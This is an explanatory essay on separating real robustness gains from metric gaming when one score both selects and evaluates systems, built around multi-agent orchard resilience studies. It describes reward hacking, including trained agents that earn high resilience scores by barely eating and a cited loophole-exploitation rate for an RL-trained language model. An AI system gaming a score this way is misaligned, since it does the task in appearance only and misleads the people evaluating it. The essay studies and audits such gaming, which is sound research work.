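# Telling learned robustness from metric gaming when the training metric is also the evaluation metric

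## Why a score used in training is weak evidence of success

In machine learning, a score is a number that represents how well a system does its task. Developers use scores while building a system, either by training it to raise the score or by training several versions and keeping the one that scores highest. They also report a score as the result once the system is finished, and often it is the same score. A score used in both ways is a *selecting score*. When a selecting score rises, the system may have improved at the task or only at raising the score.

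This problem is serious in research on robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep working when something goes wrong. Researchers can't observe robustness while the system is running normally. They have to disrupt the system and score how it responds, and that score can differ greatly from how robust the system actually is.

### Two agents and sixteen apples

A small game from *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) illustrates the problem. Two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid with sixteen apples in the middle. An agent that reaches an apple eats it and gets a *reward* of 1, the signal it learns from. Eaten apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, a rule also used in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017).

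*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives the regrowth probabilities for Commons Harvest, the larger game that inspired this one. An eaten apple returns with probability 0.025 per step if there are three or more apples within two squares (an average wait of 40 steps), 0.005 if there are two (200 steps), and 0.001 if there is one (1,000 steps). If there are none, it never returns, so eating the last apple in a patch permanently stops the patch from regrowing. A lone agent has no reason to eat that apple until the game is nearly over, but with two agents, each has a reason to eat it before the other does.

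An *episode* is one play of the game from start to finish, say 1,000 steps. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its moves, usually a neural network, and training changes the policy over many episodes so that it collects more reward. Many things in a run are random, such as the network's starting values, the squares where the agents begin, and which apples regrow. A *seed* is the number that determines all these random choices. The same method with a different seed gives a different run, and often a noticeably different policy.

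Now suppose the experimenter removes most of the apples at step 500. This is a *disruption*, a change the experimenter imposes during an episode. Switching off one of the agents would be another. The *disruption schedule* sets the timing, type and severity of disruptions, and it is fixed if these are the same in every episode. The experimenter might score the agents by the number of apples they eat after step 500, as a share of what they would have eaten without the disruption.

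### Robustness and resilience

There are two different ways for the agents to do well here. They might keep eating at a decent rate while the trouble lasts, or they might suffer badly and then bring the orchard back. *Robustness* in the narrow sense is keeping up performance while a disruption acts. *Resilience* is recovering performance afterwards. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the two as separate quantities:

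$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Both formulas average (E) the reward *r* that a policy π collects, with later rewards counting slightly less through the factor γ. In the robustness formula, the disruption *u* is still active while the agents collect reward. In the resilience formula, the count starts at time *t<sub>u</sub>* from the damaged state *s<sub>u</sub>* that the disruption left, with no further disruption.

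Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between robustness and resilience with a city's power grid. Robustness is how much of the supply survives an earthquake, and resilience is how well the grid returns to normal afterward. A policy can have either without the other. Some policies recover from many unusual starting positions but keep making errors when there is steady noise in their observations. Others handle steady noise well but fail when they start from a damaged state, often because such states were rare in training.

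The field uses "robustness" and "resilience" inconsistently. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) follows the engineering convention, in which robustness means only resisting change, while resilience includes recovery and adaptation. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) defines a group's resilience broadly enough to include anticipating a disruption, preparing for it, resisting it, recovering from it and making lasting changes. In the broad everyday sense, robustness covers both resistance and recovery, and the narrow sense matters only when a system does one without the other.

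Asking what a claim of robustness leaves out is more useful than policing the word. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that robustness always relates a target that stays stable to a modifier that somebody changes. It also needs a domain (which changes count) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). "The agents are robust" specifies none of these. A complete claim would be that the number of apples the pair eats per episode falls by at most a tenth when something removes up to three quarters of the apples, at any step. The advantage of a claim this specific is that evidence can show it to be wrong.

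### What would tell a real gain from a gamed one

Suppose training raises the score from 0.60 to 0.80. The experimenter can test that gain by training and testing again with new seeds, by introducing disruptions the agents never encountered, and by replacing the score with an *independent measure*. An independent measure is meant to measure the same goal, but it was not used in training or selection and does not share the known errors of the score used for selection. *Learned robustness* is an improvement that persists in all three tests. *Metric gaming* is a rise in the score without a matching rise in what the score is meant to measure, and it shows up as a gain that shrinks or disappears in at least one of the tests.

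These definitions deliberately refer only to what an observer would see, because gaming does not require an intent to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking, the usual name for this behaviour in trained agents, as often being the exact optimisation of the objective that the designers wrote down, which differs from the one they had in mind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, points to accounts in which qualities that a test omits stay underdeveloped without any malicious agent. The researcher does not have to be dishonest either, since picking the best run and reporting its score feels like ordinary good practice.

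The three checks also show why the original rise from 0.60 to 0.80 is weak evidence that the agents learned to recover. Evidence for a claim is strong when we would be surprised to see it if the claim were false. Training is designed to raise the score used for selection, so that score will probably rise whether the agents learn to recover or find a quirk in the scoring. A failure to rise would be quite informative because it would be unexpected in either case.

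The gain may still be partly real. Perhaps 0.08 of the 0.20 holds up under every check. Most results in practice are probably mixtures like this, so it is more useful to estimate how much of a gain is real than to ask whether it is real or gamed.

### Where the extra comes from

Inflated gains have three main sources, and they call for different remedies.

A published score can be high partly because of luck in choosing runs. For example, a team trains twenty pairs of agents by the same method, each with a different seed, and publishes the best pair's score. Another group trains a new pair by that method and gets a score near the average of the twenty. The difference is *selection inflation*, the part of a reported gain that comes from picking the best of several noisy results. Some of the best pair's lead may be real, since some seeds do produce better policies than others, but even a real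 lead is weak evidence about the method.

Changing only the random seed can make the same method produce noticeably different scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), although the method was the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows that the problem persists in newer systems. It repeated one recipe for fine-tuning a language model with different seeds, and the results spread roughly twice as widely as the error bar people usually quote, which does not cover differences between training runs. A claimed gain has to exceed that spread to be credible. Commercial developers also face the temptation to report only their best result, and on a larger scale.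 Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by user votes, let a few companies test variants in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4.

Agents can also raise the score by exploiting its quirks. Suppose the score counts the apples on the tree at the end of the episode, as a sign that the agents look after their supply. The agents learn to stand still, and the score rises while they eat almost nothing. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes this kind of flaw in the scoring rule from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment is flawed. If a bug skips the removal of apples whenever fewer than five are on the tree, agents can avoid the disruption by stripping the tree just before step 500. The distinction is not always clear, but it helps in deciding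 whether to change the score or fix the environment.

There is some evidence that training on rewards makes models exploit loopholes more often. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one model family under one protocol, so the survey seems right to treat it as only suggestive.

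Finally, a score can rise because agents have adapted to the specific disruptions used in training. In every training episode the apples vanish at step 500, so agents that can see the clock learn to stop eating at step 480 and let the tree fill up. If the apples vanish at step 300 instead, the tree is still half empty when it happens. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, and it extends beyond timing. Across more than 82,000 experiments, Li and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of disruption did not reliably carry over to another. Policies that withstood noise in every agent's actions could fail when noise affected one agent's observations.

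This last source is hard to classify. Agents that prepare for step 500 have learned something, and they lose less when the apples are removed. The gain is accurate for a claim about removals at step 500 but inflated for one about disruptions in general, which is why Freiesleben and Grote's insistence on naming the domain matters in practice.

### An effect from nothing

Researchers in other sciences analyzed this problem earlier. The best-known treatment is *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009). A circular analysis, or "double dipping", uses the same data first to select what to look at and then to test it.

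Their main demonstration used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted a decoder that could tell from brain activity which kind of object a person saw and which judgment they were making. Most of the small cubes of tissue in a scan, called voxels, were uninformative, so the researchers first kept only those that responded differently between some pair of conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training the decoder on odd-numbered scanning runs and testing it on even-numbered runs. Accuracy was above 90% for both questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

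They then fed random numbers through the same procedure, and the results were equivalent.

The researchers made their mistake before splitting the data, when they selected voxels using all the runs. Among thousands of voxels of pure noise, a few will by accident behave consistently in both the odd and even runs, and this filter keeps them. The selection therefore ensured that the test data would agree with the training data. When the researchers selected voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the circular analysis had made decoding of the judgment and decoding of the object's category look equally good. With independent selection, decoding of the judgment fell to chance, while decoding of the category fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant.

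The same problem arises in the apple experiment with twenty seeds, with training runs in place of voxels. It also arises despite a clean split at the end if someone has already used the test episodes to choose the method.

The trouble also affects searches for things that do exist. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D, then located it by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D. The search used rigorous statistics and found the region. But voxels at its edge were selected partly because noise had raised their response to A, so the region seemed to prefer A to B. A test for this false preference should have given about 5 false alarms in 100 at the threshold used, but it gave 20.

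*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a simpler example. A treatment leaves the average firing rate of a group of neurons unchanged, but when researchers sort the neurons by their activity before treatment, the less active ones seem to speed up and the more active ones to slow down. Sorting on a noisy baseline is enough to produce this pattern, because neurons whose first measurement was low partly by chance will tend to measure higher the next time, even without treatment. For the same reason, the top-scoring run of twenty will tend to score closer to the average when it is measured again.

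Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not rest on the circular part and the distortion may be small. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) puts the number of affected studies in that field at more than three thousand over a decade, but its wider notion of circularity includes presenting known facts as new discoveries. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results", which explains part of its attraction.

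### When the judge is also part of the system

A score can be circular even when the judge's errors are consistent rather than random. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) examines search systems, where large language models increasingly replace the people who used to decide whether a document answers a query. The first hazard it lists is circularity, in which the evaluator's signal leaks into the system being evaluated. This can happen by accident, through training data or shared rules of thumb, even when the teams building the system and the evaluator work independently. In the extreme case, the same model ranks the documents and then grades the ranking. The paper compares this to taking the top ten documents from BM25, a classic ranking formula, and defining them as the relevant ones. BM25 would then get a perfect score by definition, which would not be evidence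 that it ranks documents well.

To measure the effect, Dietz and colleagues used the 60 best entries from a 2024 retrieval competition and Umbrela, an evaluator that uses a language model to grade documents. On the original entries, Umbrela's ordering of two systems differed from the human judges' ordering in only about 8% of pairs. The researchers then re-sorted every entry's documents by Umbrela's grades. Human judges found the re-sorted results better, so the change was a real improvement, and the researchers recommend it to developers.

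Then they used Umbrela to grade the re-sorted results. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Human judges gave the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. This set-up is about as circular as possible, because the same grades were used to order the documents and then to score that order. A milder leak would presumably inflate scores less. More data would have closed a gap caused by chance, but not this one, because Umbrela makes the same errors each time and the re-sorting had built those errors into the results. Distortion of this kind, in which a measure has influenced the outputs it scores, is called *metric interference*.

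It also made comparisons between systems less reliable. Disagreement with the human judges rose from 8% to 18% of system pairs. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree (1 means identical order), fell from 0.84 to 0.63. It was 0.44 among the top twenty systems, the group that matters for deciding which is best.

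## How a resilience score is computed, and how it can rise without better recovery

The two-agent apple study uses the *cooperative resilience score* both to rank the behaviour used for training and to report its results. Judging whether a rise in the score reflects better recovery requires first knowing what makes the score rise, and the formula is short enough to check by hand.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues introduced the score in 2024 and tested it in Commons Harvest Open, a version of the apple game with several trees. Agents can move, turn and fire a beam that sends a rival far from the apples. A tree disappears once agents have taken all its apples. Some groups learned to play by reinforcement learning, with no deliberate disruptions during training. In other groups, the language model GPT-4 chose each agent's moves from a written description of what the agent could see.

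The researchers disrupted these groups in two ways. In nine scenarios, apples disappeared once, twice or three times per episode. Each time, every apple had a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of disappearing, though each tree kept at least one. In three other scenarios, two bots that harvest without restraint temporarily joined the game.

### From two curves to one number

The score combines four indicators of how well the group is doing: apples per agent, trees per agent, how equally the agents share the harvest, and how hungry they are. Each indicator has a *reference curve* R(t), which gives its level at each step without a disruption, and a disrupted curve P(t), which gives its level at each step when a disruption begins at *t<sub>d</sub>*. The disrupted curve reaches its lowest point at *t<sub>f</sub>*. The period under study ends at *t<sub>r</sub>*, usually the end of the episode or the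 last step before another disruption.

Two ratios then compare the curves, one on the way down and one from the low point onwards:

$$F = \frac{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt} \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R(t)\,dt}$$

F is the *failure profile* and G the *recovery profile*. Both equal 1 if the disruption made no difference, and they can exceed 1 if the group did better than its reference. The score for one indicator weights them by how long each phase lasted:

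$$J = \frac{t_d + F\,(t_f - t_d) + G\,(t_r - t_f)}{t_r}$$

This formula comes from B. M. Ayyub's 2014 work on engineered systems that face several hazards. Finally, the harmonic mean merges the scores of the K indicators into one:

$$\rho = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{J_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Take the two agents and their single tree, with an episode of 1,000 steps and a removal at step 500. Undisturbed, the tree holds steady at 10 apples. The removal leaves 6, the agents go on eating, and the count falls in a straight line to 2 at step 600. Then it climbs in a straight line back to 10 at step 1,000. The average is 4 apples on the way down and 6 on the way up, so F = 0.4 and G = 0.6:

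$$J = \frac{500 + 0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 400}{1000} = 0.78$$

If the other three indicators score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the harmonic mean is 0.76, compared with 0.795 for an ordinary average. The researchers chose the harmonic mean because it lies closer to the lowest value, and they did not want a group to make up for failing in one respect by excelling in the others.

Readers who try to reproduce a score from the later papers will find that the printed formula doesn't match the reported values. *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), the January version of the two-agent study, defines each profile as the integral of the ratio P/R. In an undisturbed run that ratio is always 1, so each profile equals the length of its phase, and the formula then multiplies by that length again. With the phase lengths from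 the example, an undisturbed run would score 170.5, but the paper states that a run matching its reference scores 1, and it reports averages such as 0.889. The 2024 formula does give 1, so the mismatch is almost certainly a notation error, unless the code shows otherwise.

The code would still be worth checking, because the two natural repairs to the printed version, the 2024 ratio of integrals and the average of P/R over the phase, can give different scores. If the reference is 10 apples for half of a phase and 2 for the other half, while the disrupted curve is 5 and then 2, the ratio of integrals is 0.58 and the average ratio is 0.75.

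### Full marks for the time before the disruption

Suppose performance after the disruption averages a fraction *q* of the reference, and the episode lasts T steps. The score for that indicator is then

$$J = \frac{t_d + q\,(T - t_d)}{T}$$

Every step before the disruption counts as perfect, whatever the agents did. With q = 0.6, the score is 0.80 if the disruption comes at step 500 of 1,000 and 0.64 if it comes at step 100, although the agents lose the same share of their performance either way. Agents whose performance drops to zero at step 500 and stays there score 0.50. Counting the time before a disruption makes some sense for a bridge, since years without an incident are part of what its owner wants, but in a simulation the experimenter chooses when the disruption comes.

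If the disruption comes at the same step for every policy, the head start narrows the gap between policies on a single indicator but can't change which one does better. A rise in q from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the score only from 0.80 to 0.90, so the head start inflates scores but understates improvement.

The head start can change how groups rank once their indicator scores are combined with a harmonic mean. Suppose the disruption at step 500 leaves three of a group's indicators untouched and wipes out the fourth. The wiped-out indicator still scores 0.50, and the group gets 0.80. Another group keeps 55% of its reference on all four indicators and gets 0.775. Without the head start, the first group would score 0 and the second 0.55, which is the ranking the harmonic mean was meant to produce.

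Cumulative consumption, one of the indicators in the 2026 study, makes the head start larger. It is the running total of apples an agent has eaten. If an agent eats one apple every ten steps until the disruption at step 500 and then never eats again, its total stays at 50, while the reference climbs from 50 to 100 and averages 75. That makes q = 0.67 and the score 0.83, even though the agent ate nothing for half of the episode. A running total also can't fall, so its lowest point is at the disruption, and the failure profile drops out of the formula.

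Measures from other fields show how to avoid this. *Do Resilience Metrics of Water Distribution Systems Really Assess Resilience?* (2023) describes one that uses the percentage of water that customers receive during only the failure period. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which tests simulated household robots, divides the extra effort of recovery by the work remaining when the disruption began. Someone still has to choose when measurement stops, and a report by MITRE, a US research organisation, includes a figure on how the choice of time window affects the result.

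### A low reference is easy to match

The 2024 method compares each policy's performance after a disruption with that same policy's undisturbed run. Suppose one pair of agents would eat 40 apples in an undisturbed second half and eats 38 after a disruption, keeping 95% of its performance. Another pair falls from 100 apples to 70, keeping 70%. The first pair scores higher, although the second eats far more apples both with and without the disruption.

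A developer who selects for this score may therefore get agents that do worse in calm conditions. Agents that eat hardly anything have little to lose, and the 2026 study found overly cautious policies with high scores.

The same problem affects a comparison in the 2024 paper. When greedy bots joined the game, the GPT-4 groups scored higher than the reinforcement learning groups in all three scenarios. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 agents adapted. After the bots left, the trend in the number of apples changed in the GPT-4 games but continued as before in the other groups. That explanation may be right, but they also describe the GPT-4 agents as harvesting quickly with little understanding of regrowth, so those agents' undisturbed run was probably poor as well. The number of apples each group had left, with and without bots, would help distinguish the two explanations.

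Five of the eleven researchers behind the 2024 paper later changed the reference. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication, in an orchard of six trees where a greedy bot is always present. The researchers acknowledge that scores against different baselines are hard to compare across groups, so for each indicator they took each of the four groups' median level over time and used the median of those four values as the reference for all of them.

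On this version of the score, people did better than the GPT-4 agents across the nine scenarios. Exchanging messages helped the GPT-4 agents considerably and people only a little. The researchers then ran a longer test of 1,000 steps with slower regrowth. They tested only people, because the GPT-4 groups had been emptying the orchard before step 250. People who could talk to each other scored above 0.79 in every scenario.

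A shared reference removes the advantage of a poor baseline, but the score then depends on more than the response to disruption. A group that always leaves more apples on the trees will score higher even if it loses just as much to a disruption as other groups do. The human groups did leave more apples and trees, so some of their lead may reflect general restraint. They also played the scenarios in order of increasing difficulty, and practice could have offset the harsher disruptions. Reporting scores against both references, alongside raw apple counts, would make such results much easier to interpret.

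### When a worse first response scores higher

If two disruptions strike in one episode, the group gets a score for each, *a* and then *b*. The 2024 paper combines them like this, setting results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1:

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\,\big(1 + b - a\big)$$

The second factor is a bonus for improving. The researchers' definition of cooperative resilience includes transformation, and they wanted to reward groups that come out of one disruption better prepared for the next. But a group that scores 0.6 and then 0.9 gets a higher overall score (0.975) than a group that scores 0.9 both times (0.90).

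Multiplying out the brackets shows why:

$$\frac{a+b}{2}(1+b-a) = \frac{a(1-a) + b(1+b)}{2}$$

The derivative with respect to *a* is ½ − *a*, so a better first response raises the result only until *a* reaches 0.5 and lowers it after that, whatever *b* is. The caps can hide this change but don't reverse it. Since *a*(1 − *a*) is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, a group that nearly collapses at first, scoring 0.1, and then scores 0.9 gets 0.90, the same as a group that scores 0.9 both times. Scores of 0.5 and then 0.95 give 1.05, which the cap reduces to 1, the same result as two flawless responses.

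Most first responses probably fall in the range where doing better lowers the score. In the 2024 scenarios with two disruptions, the disruptions occur at steps 50 and 250. Given the head start, *a* exceeds 0.5 in those scenarios when the agents keep more than 37.5% of their reference.

The head start can also produce an improvement bonus when the agents haven't improved. Suppose disruptions occur at steps 200 and 600 of 1,000, and the agents keep 60% of their reference after each. If *t<sub>d</sub>* counts from the start of the episode, as the formula suggests, then a = 0.73 and b = 0.84, because more steps came before the later disruption. The combined score is 0.87, higher than either a or b.

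Some of the 2024 results surprised the researchers. Reinforcement learning groups scored higher with three mild disruptions than with two, and higher with two medium disruptions than with two mild ones. GPT-4 groups did no worse with three medium disruptions than with two, and scored the same with two severe disruptions as with two medium ones. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the results on the number of disruptions to the transformation bonus, which rewards growing tolerance, and those on severity to agent dynamics, environmental conditions and variability between scenarios. They see this as evidence that the score captures adaptation other measures miss.

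A more mundane explanation is that the combination rule can give a higher result when disruptions are harsher, because a harsher disruption lowers *a*. If *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while *b* stays at 0.8, the result rises from 0.765 to 0.825. Harsher disruptions would normally lower *b* too, and *b* counts for more, so the result rises only when the second response holds up fairly well. Chance could also be responsible, since the curves in the paper average only five episodes.

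The reinforcement learning groups seem unlikely to learn from one disruption to the next. The paper describes their policies as feedforward networks, which keep no memory between steps. After training, such agents can respond differently to a later disruption only because the orchard is in a different state. The heat maps show only combined scores, and separate values of *a* and *b* would resolve much of the uncertainty.

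Other measures have the same flaw. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, defines multi-step task resilience as the number of tasks in which an agent recovers from its own early errors, divided by the total number of multi-step tasks. As printed, this formula gives a score of zero to an agent that never makes an error. The compendium also includes an adaptability measure that subtracts an agent's performance without examples from its performance with a few, so an agent can raise its score by doing worse without examples.

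### What such a score shows that total reward hides

There is still a good case for scoring the response to a disruption, because total reward can hide a poor one. Suppose two groups each eat 150 apples in an episode and so earn the same total reward. One eats 75 in each half. The other eats 100 before the disruption and 50 after it, and ends with a nearly bare tree. The resilience score compares what happened after the disruption with what would have happened without it, and its indicators for apples and trees can register damage before the harvest falls.

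*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* tested ten systems on 400 simulated household tasks. Two of them, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share, 56.3% and 55.8%, but the effort they spent recovering from trouble differed by a factor of 4.8. Success rate alone would have hidden that difference. The researchers then used their measures to guide changes to the systems and reported that recovery cost fell, so recovery cost was used both to choose the changes and to evaluate them.

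The cooperative resilience score is less sensitive to recovery than its formula suggests. When the reference is flat, the split into failure and recovery doesn't affect the score, which depends only on average performance after the disruption. For example, suppose three groups are disrupted at step 500 of a 1,000-step episode. The first drops to 20% of its reference and climbs steadily back to 100%. The second drops to 60% and stays there. The third declines steadily from 100% to 20% until the episode ends. All three score 0.80 on that indicator.

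This applies to the comparison of people with GPT-4 agents, because its shared reference is a single constant for each indicator. The score is a useful measure of how much performance a group kept overall, but a group heading for collapse can score the same as one that has recovered. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a similar range of responses in insect colonies, some of which resist a disturbance while others reroute their work or slowly rebuild. To tell such responses apart, a study could also report the level at the end of the episode and the time taken to return to, say, 90% of the reference.

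### A checklist for auditing a robustness score

An auditor can find most of these problems without training an agent, by feeding invented curves into the formula and looking at the results.

- Score an undisturbed run. If the result differs from the value the paper gives for "no loss", find out whether the formula or the code is wrong.
- Score a run in which everything stops at the disruption. That is the real bottom of the scale.
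- Move the disruption earlier and later while keeping the proportional loss the same.
- Score a policy that does almost nothing, with and without the disruption, and put the raw quantities beside the result.
- Make one response worse and leave everything else alone. The score should never go up.
- Compare a recovering, a flat and a declining curve with the same average.
- Check that a higher value means a better outcome for every indicator. A hunger index that nobody has turned around will reward hunger.
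- Ask for the score of each indicator and each disruption separately, before any averaging.

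## A case in full, from ranked trajectories to trained agents

The two-agent study that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues first posted in January 2026 starts by ranking trajectories by resilience score and ends by reporting resilience scores, with several steps in between. The researchers argue that these steps keep the study from being directly circular. To judge that argument, we need to follow what each step passes on to the next.

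### Five hundred random runs

The data came from two untrained agents that moved at random around the 8-by-8 orchard for 1,000 steps per episode. At step 500 a disruption removed apples with a fixed probability, always leaving at least one so that the episode could continue. The researchers recorded 500 episodes, or *trajectories*, and ranked them by the score that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had introduced in 2024.

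Every trajectory came from the same random policy, so a high rank doesn't reflect better decisions. In one episode the agents may have drifted away from the tree, and in another the disruption may have spared more apples. The ranking still shows which situations tend to go with a high score, but none of the 500 recordings shows a pair of agents changing their behaviour in response to the loss. If the trained agents can recover, they must have learned to do so later.

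Imitating these recordings would at best reproduce a lucky episode of random movement. The researchers instead used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Agents trained on that reward can then look for situations better than any in the recordings.

### From a ranking to a reward

The learned reward is a function R that gives a number to each state of the game, meaning each arrangement of agents and apples. The total for trajectory *i*, *S<sub>i</sub>*, is the sum of R over every step. The researchers adjusted R's parameters, θ, so that higher-ranked trajectories would have higher totals.

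They did this in two ways. The margin-based method takes pairs in which trajectory *i* ranks above trajectory *j* and tries to make this penalty small:

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - (S_i - S_j)\big)$$

The penalty is zero once the better trajectory's total exceeds the other's by at least the margin δ. In some variants the margin is always 1, and in others it equals the difference between the two resilience scores. Suppose the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and the totals are 12 and 11.5. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 0.5, so fitting will push the totals further apart. If the margin is instead the score difference of 0.3, the penalty is zero because the totals already differ by 0.5.

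The probabilistic method turns the totals into the chance that *i* ranks above *j*:

$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_i} + e^{S_j}}$$

It then looks for the θ that makes the observed ranking most likely. In the example, the chance is 62%, and a larger lead would raise it.

The researchers also varied which pairs of trajectories they compared. Five hundred trajectories make 124,750 possible pairs, from which they chose random pairs, neighbours in the ranking, or a mix of the two. Neighbours have nearly equal scores, so their order means little, and comparing them is probably least useful for learning the reward.

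Finally, R took three forms: a weighted sum of handcrafted features that the researchers designed for the orchard, a linear function of the full state, and a neural network. The margin-based method has six variants (two margins, three ways of drawing pairs) and the probabilistic method has three, which makes nine for each form of R and 27 configurations in all.

R scores one state at a time, so it can't reward recovery as such. A tree with ten apples gets the same reward whether the agents rebuilt it from two or never let it shrink. But R can reward agents for keeping the orchard in the kinds of states that were associated with high ranks, which may well speed up regrowth.

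### Training, and a gap in the description

The researchers used each kind of learned reward in two ways. In the resilience-based approach, agents received only the learned reward. In the hybrid approach, each agent also received a reward for the apples it ate itself. If the researchers trained agents both ways for all 27 configurations, they had 54 candidates to choose from.

The agents learned through PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through small updates. Training lasted 500 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Unlike the agents in the original Commons Harvest game, these could see the whole grid.

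The main text doesn't make clear whether apples also vanished during this training, so a reader can't tell whether the agents could have learned the timing. The agents were "trained for 500 episodes of 1000 steps" and then evaluated with the same removal at step 500 as in the rankings, which could mean that the removal came only in the evaluation. But the researchers later justify their new test by citing the risk of evaluating under "the same disruption protocol used during training". "Training" there may include the ranking step, or it may mean that apples were removed at step 500 in each of the 500 training episodes.

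### High scores from eating little

The researchers then compared the candidates under the familiar disruption, the removal of apples at step 500. Several candidates fitted with the probabilistic method scored high on resilience, but their agents were overly cautious, preserving the apples and collecting little reward.

This is metric gaming, and the researchers caught it. The apple count is accurate, since a group that leaves its food on the tree does keep the tree healthy. But the score is supposed to reflect the welfare of the whole group, and agents that barely eat are a poor example of group welfare. A developer who picked the candidate with the highest resilience score could easily have ended up with such a pair.

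To avoid this, the researchers chose by four criteria together:

- high resilience
- high cumulative reward
- few episodes in which the agents ate the last apple
- low variance between episodes

A hybrid configuration with handcrafted features and margin-based fitting consistently did best, so they used it in the final test. The main text gives no weights for the criteria, so another team couldn't reproduce the choice exactly from it. The procedure is still much better than choosing by the score alone. However, because reward and last-apple events had helped to choose the method, they could no longer serve as independent measures in the final test.

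### What the circularity argument rules out

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that they use the score both to build the ranking and as an evaluation metric, but write that this "does not introduce direct circularity". Their reason is that the agents receive only the learned reward during training, never the score. The learned reward depends on the current state, whereas the score depends on a whole episode.

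The argument is correct but limited. A reward based on single states can't easily convey some quirks of the score, such as the bonus for doing better after a second disruption than after a first. An agent trained directly on the score could discover that a poor first response can raise its score. These agents had no way to discover this, because each ranked trajectory contained only one disruption and the reward they received had no term for improvement.

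Other quirks of the score pass easily into the learned reward. "Many apples on the tree" is a property of a state, so a reward function can favor it at every step. The overly cautious agents show that this happened. They had never received the score either, but their reward was learned from trajectories ranked by it, and they reached high scores in a way the score's designers didn't want.

So "no direct circularity" rules out only one way the score can influence the agents. The most obvious remaining way is through the ranking. The score determines which trajectories rank higher, the reward is learned from that ranking, and the agents learn to maximize the reward. If the score ranks the wrong trajectory higher, the learned reward will contain the same error. In the variants whose margin equals the gap between two scores, the reward depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

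The score can also influence the agents through a second route, the choice of configuration, which bypasses the learned reward. The researchers computed the score on trained agents and kept the configuration partly because it did well. An agent can therefore be the product of selection by the score without ever receiving it.

Apples vanished at step 500 in all the ranked episodes and all the episodes used to choose a configuration. A reward or policy suited to that one event would have looked good at every stage before the final test. The researchers saw this risk and changed the disruptions for the final test, which removes much of this overlap, though apple removal returns there at a different step.

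The study's second experiment used a larger orchard, where some of the routes differed. The researchers reused the configuration selected in the small orchard without choosing among candidates again, but they learned a new reward from 400 new random trajectories, again ranked by the score.

| Route from the score to the agents | Final test, small orchard | Test in the larger orchard |
|---|---|---|
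| Agents receive the score as their reward | Closed | Closed |
| The score ranks the trajectories behind the learned reward | Open | Open, with 400 new trajectories |
| The score helps to choose the configuration | Open | Open only through the earlier choice |
| The test repeats a familiar disruption | Partly open: removal at a new step, plus two new types | Partly open: removal only, in a new orchard |
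| The score is also a reported result | Open | Open |

An open route means that inflation could enter there. How much did enter is a separate matter, and the results give some indication.

### Three disruptions in 5,000 steps

For the final test, the researchers lengthened the episodes from 1,000 steps to 5,000 and placed a disruption at each quarter mark. Apples vanished at step 1,250. From step 2,500 they grew back more slowly for a while. From step 3,750 to step 3,900, one agent lost control and moved at random.

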